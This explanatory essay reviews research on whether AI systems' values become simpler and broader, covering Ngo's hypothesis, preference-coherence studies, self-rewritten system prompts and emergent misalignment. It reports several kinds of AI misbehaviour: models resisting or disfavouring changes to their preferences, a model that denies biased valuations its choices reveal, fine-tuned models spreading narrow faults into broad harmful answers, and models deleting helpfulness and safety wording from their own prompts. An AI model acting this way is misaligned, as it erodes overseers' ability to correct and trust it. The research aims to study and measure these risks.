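Ngo thinks AI systems may systematize their values much less than people do. He thinks human brains are far more limited than artificial networks in size and learning data, so people have a greater need for simple ideas. AI systems may also lack the urge to systematize that he sees in human morality.

An AI system's values should change slowly during training, because each adjustment changes its network only slightly. Values that depend on the network's early layers may last even longer, because those layers can be harder to change. Developers might also limit large changes to keep the system's behaviour reliable. But they also have reasons to add more pressure towards simplicity, because simplicity helps a system apply its skills to new tasks. If they reward a system for accurately describing its intentions before it acts, it might also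 come to favour intentions that are quick to describe.

Some writers imagine a system that cares only about producing some pointless arrangement of molecules. Ngo doubts that simplification would go that far, because such a goal would be unlike anything the system had valued before. It might also not be the simplest goal, since an advanced system would have concepts at many levels of abstraction. Such a system might be able to state "gain power" briefly, and "help people flourish" almost as briefly.

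Ruthenis objected that people mostly systematize their values by doing moral philosophy, with words and arguments, which hardly resembles how training adjusts a network's connections. The human cases therefore give little reason to think that training by itself would merge an AI system's values. In Ngo's account, a system could also reason about how its values fit together, and training could then build the conclusions into its connections. He accepts that the whole idea is very speculative.

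### Coherence, simplicity and breadth

Ngo predicted that AI systems' values would become simpler and broader. Much of the research since then has instead measured coherence. Values can have any one of these three properties without having all of them.

| Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Choices fit together, for instance by being transitive. | A model ranks 500 outcomes without contradiction, but no short rule explains the ranking. |
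| Simplicity | A short set of rules covers the choices and leaves few exceptions. | A model always picks whichever option comes first, so it contradicts itself when someone swaps the options. |
| Breadth | The same value affects many kinds of situation. | A model gives some harmful answers on every subject, in no consistent pattern. |

### Five hundred outcomes in one ranking

A language model is a network that learns to predict text, and developers usually train it further to act as an assistant. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether 23 such models had coherent preferences. They used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to choose between two events. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, in case a model simply favoured the first option.

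They then estimated a utility for each event, which is a number for how much the model prefers it. Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The chance that a model chooses event *x* over event *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the gap between the two into a probability. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 73% of the time. The better one set of utilities predicts all of a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

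Models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge had firmer preferences, and utilities predicted their choices better. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

This is good evidence of coherence but weak evidence of simplicity. The 500 events form 124,750 pairs, so recording an arbitrary choice for each pair would take 124,750 bits. If the choices are perfectly transitive, a ranking of the events captures them all in only about 3,770 bits, but that ranking could still be arbitrary. To show that a model's values were simple, researchers would have to find a rule that predicted most of its choices and was much shorter than the ranking, such as "prefer whatever saves more lives".

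One of the study's results counts against that rule. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utility of saving *N* lives often followed the curve *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*. If a model's choices depended only on the number of lives, one such curve would fit every country. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o fit different curves for different countries, and they implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly.

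Larger models also treated some events more consistently as means to others. The researchers invented 20 situations in which one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good result. Larger models' utilities for the starting points were closer to the values those chances implied, but this pattern disappeared when the chances were unrealistic.

Mazeika and colleagues also presented models with futures in which one of their preferences had reversed. Larger models were more inclined to rank such a future low when the preference was strong. This fits Ngo's guess that early advanced systems would be conservative, but the researchers note that it doesn't show that models actively resist attempts to change their values.

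### The same statement at seven strengths

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, objected that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. They thought it better to test whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

Ajayi and colleagues took 100 statements from the same collection and built a seven-step ladder from each. The original statement was step 4, with three weaker versions below it and three stronger ones above. An invented ladder about wildlife might start with "one injured turtle recovers", reach "the turtles on one beach recover" at step 4, and end with "every threatened species of turtle recovers". They kept only ladders whose order another model, GPT-5.5, could reconstruct.

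Each model then compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. As the steps get stronger, the model should choose the ladder's statement at least as often as before. A model that chose it 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% of the time would pass. If the fifth rate were 48%, the model would fail, because it would have chosen a better outcome less often than the worse one before it. The table shows how often the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed when they answered at once and when they reasoned before answering.

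| Model | Answered at once | Reasoned first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Mini did better than the full-size model in both columns, so coherence did not rise steadily with size. Reasoning raised the scores of all three models, and Nano with reasoning did better than the full-size model without it. But reasoning lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5-Hybrid, from 79.5% to 70.7%. The average across all 16 combinations of model and setting was 59.5%, and the best was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, at 80.1%.

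When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, so confusion about the ladders doesn't explain the failures. The models became inconsistent when they compared those steps with something else.

The test is strict about reversals, counting even a single small dip as a failure. Many of the reversals must have been small, because steadily rising curves fitted the results well on average (an R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit). The test is also lenient, because the rates only have to avoid falling, so a model that always rejected the ladder's statement, however strong, would pass every time. Opus 4.6's rates were nearly flat from step to step. Reasoning also made the GPT-5.4 models less likely to show a clear upward trend, even though they passed more often. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from models that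 choose by topic and ignore how much is at stake.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Mazeika and colleagues compared models across a wide range of ability and looked for contradictions within a fixed list, whereas Ajayi and colleagues tested whether preferences carried over to altered statements. Size is also a poor guide to what a model has learned, because developers often train small models on the output of larger ones. Ajayi and colleagues suspect this may even make the smaller models more coherent.

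Scores varied by subject. With reasoning, models passed 89% of the time on ladders about life and species, but only 39% on ladders about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements about freedom and religion in their training text. If that is right, training them on more text of the same kind would not remove the contradictions.

### What reasoning does to a model's values

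Wei Dai suggested that people may simplify their values because they can put only a few into words at a time. If so, reasoning in words might simplify a model's values too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, offer some evidence on this. They surveyed 106 models and scored their answers on ten values from a well-known psychological theory, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence.

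On average, step-by-step reasoning changed all ten scores, but only slightly. Hedonism (valuing pleasure) rose most, by 0.056, followed by achievement, by 0.047, while power fell by 0.014. These are changes in how much weight each value gets. If reasoning reduced many values to a few, some scores should collapse while others grew. Reasoning also made the models 10% to 14% less responsive to prompts about economic conditions, social norms and hierarchy, but 13% more responsive to prompts about risk.

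Zhang and colleagues compared the models with about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. In three model families, answers clustered more tightly in newer versions than in older ones. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than the people of any country. This doesn't show that the models simplified their values, because a model can give steady answers and still hold all ten values. The researchers also fixed the number of values in advance, so they couldn't tell whether a single principle lay behind them.

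Short answers may be a poor guide to what a model does at greater length. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave five small models everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should make her state of health public. They estimated each model's priorities among 301 values in two ways, from its choices and from the order of its arguments in longer answers. The two sets of priorities were only weakly correlated, and training the models as assistants made the sets only modestly more consistent. Larger models may be more consistent. But much of the research on models' values relies on short answers, so it may miss how models behave in longer ones, just as a study that only asked children about sharing stickers could miss how they actually share.

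### Six models rewriting their own instructions

Developers can give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which it reads before each conversation. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, had six models write their own. In each of 54 runs, a model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and kept or discarded it. The model could repeat this until it said it was finished, usually up to 20 versions. In a third of the runs, the model's task was to improve itself. In another third, it was to make itself happier, and in the rest, the model had no set goal.

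In 22 of the runs, a model dropped at least one of four basic kinds of value word, for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty, after using it in an earlier version. The models did this in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished in all 18 of their runs, after about three versions on average. They removed more value words than they added as they shortened their prompts.
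- GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-3 Pro seldom finished. They added and removed value words at about the same rate.

xAI's Grok-4 mostly added values when its task was to improve itself. One of its prompts grew from 78 words to 212 as it listed more virtues to promote.

Sonnet compressed its prompt the most. The prompt began at 269 words, grew to 371 and ended at eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The final version no longer mentioned helpfulness or uncertainty.

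Stroganov measured the wording of the prompts rather than the models' behavior, so what looks like value systematization may only be a change in wording. Sonnet tested the eight-word prompt in more than 15 situations and found no loss of ability compared with a 50-word version, so the deleted words may have had little effect. A model can leave "be helpful" out of its instructions because training has already made it helpful, just as the woman on the bus can leave out most of her reasons. The experiment didn't change the models' connections, so it couldn't remove any value that training had put there.

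Stated values can also change without any visible effect on conduct. In one run, GPT-4o produced 101 versions and described its revisions as progress. Stroganov had GPT-4o compare unlabeled answers generated from the versions before and after 20 of these revisions, and it never reliably preferred either.

Some values lasted through the rewriting. Clarity, curiosity and honesty were in the first version, and each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without a system prompt, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models'. This suggests that the values came from training rather than from the rewriting, although each model had only three runs on each task.

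### How a narrow fault spreads

Ngo's argument depends on the broader value often being the simpler one. Research on "emergent misalignment" is relevant to that assumption. When researchers further train a well-behaved model on one kind of fault, such as writing insecure code or giving bad medical advice, the model also starts giving harmful answers to questions about other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that this effect largely disappears if the training presents the same insecure code as material for a security course. What the model generalizes therefore seems to depend on the code's apparent purpose as well as its content.

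A fault might spread because the broader rule has a shorter description. "Give harmful advice" is shorter than "give harmful advice about medicine and good advice about everything else", and both rules fit every training example. A person following the size principle might prefer the narrow rule, because it would be a suspicious coincidence under the broad rule for all the examples to concern medicine. But this kind of training usually teaches a model to predict only the answers, not which questions are asked, so the model may learn nothing from the absence of questions about other subjects.

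The broad rule is shorter only if the model already has a general concept of harmful conduct, and the same paper found signs that it does. Training data on four unrelated subjects drew on the same pattern of activity, which the paper calls a persona and which was present before the extra training. Blocking this pattern during training cut the rate of broad misconduct from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without the extra training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. If this explanation is right, training can strengthen an existing general tendency, which is easier than building a new one. That fits Ngo's view that simplicity depends on the concepts a mind already has.

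Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a training run that would keep the fault narrow. They tried 29 ways of varying the size of the adjustments during training, using one model and one subject. No run fitted the training examples at least as well and also left the model better behaved on other subjects. We would expect this if narrow solutions were harder to reach, but a search on one model can't show that none exist.

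Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, cite an argument by Soligo and others that broad misconduct is easier to produce than narrow misconduct. Their own results show that its breadth has limits. They trained models on harmful data, tested them on 822 questions, and measured how far each question was from the training examples in the original model's internal activity. The more distant the question, the less harmful the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Misconduct also fell by an average of 52.5% when they rewrote harmful advice as code, or insecure code as advice.

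A model that had adopted a single rule to do harm should have applied it as readily to questions far from its training data as to those close to it. Li and colleagues found no trend with distance in a model prompted to adopt an evil persona, but they did find one in the specially trained models. Those models seem to have learned something broader than the fault in their training data but narrower than general malice, which also resembles Ngo's compromise between simplicity and conservatism.

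The cause remains disputed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to undo the damage almost at once, but largely because the answers differed in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured effect changes with the judge or the threshold, and that some tests don't distinguish misconduct from a general loss of ability. Even if the effect is robust, it is better evidence of broad change than of values merging. In the experiment that blocked the persona, the specially trained model misbehaved in only 27.7% of cases, so it had hardly acquired a single dominant value.

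### What human development can teach

Studies of people are a poor basis for predicting how an AI system's values will change during training. A language model does not grow up among peers, which Piaget thought was very important for moral development. It learns from text that includes both rules for young children and Kant's ethics, so it has no obvious reason to go through Kohlberg's stages in order. Its developers then correct it with far more control than any parent has over a child.

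A large network also has less need to summarise than a person does, because it can store a vast number of exceptions. A model is more comparable to a person when it reasons in words, but even then the survey of 106 models found only small shifts.

Developers also choose which values to train and can explain those values. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for training its Claude models. It replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Parents seldom explain their rules in this way. Explanations should help a model deal with unforeseen cases. They might also encourage systematization, because a model trained on a rule's purpose can evaluate whether breaking the rule would serve that purpose better. Firm rules limit that risk, as Hare's simple principles do for people.

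Some lessons from the human research don't depend on how a learner grew up, including that the range of cases matters. Varied cases can make exceptions worth learning, while a learner trained on only one kind of case may settle on a rule that applies much more broadly than anyone intended.

Two motives can look the same for years if they favour the same actions, as ambition and concern for others did in moral exemplars. An AI system that is always honest presents the same problem. To find out whether it values honesty for its own sake, researchers would need cases in which a lie would serve its other aims and nothing suggests that anyone is testing it.

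Unlike psychologists, AI researchers can also save copies of a model throughout its training, give every copy the same choices, and train another copy from the same starting point on different examples. At each stage they could look for the shortest rules that predict the model's choices and count the exceptions. If Ngo is right, the rules should become shorter without many more exceptions, and the model should begin to override some values whenever they conflict with a broader one. None of the experiments on language models described here followed a model's values through training in this way.
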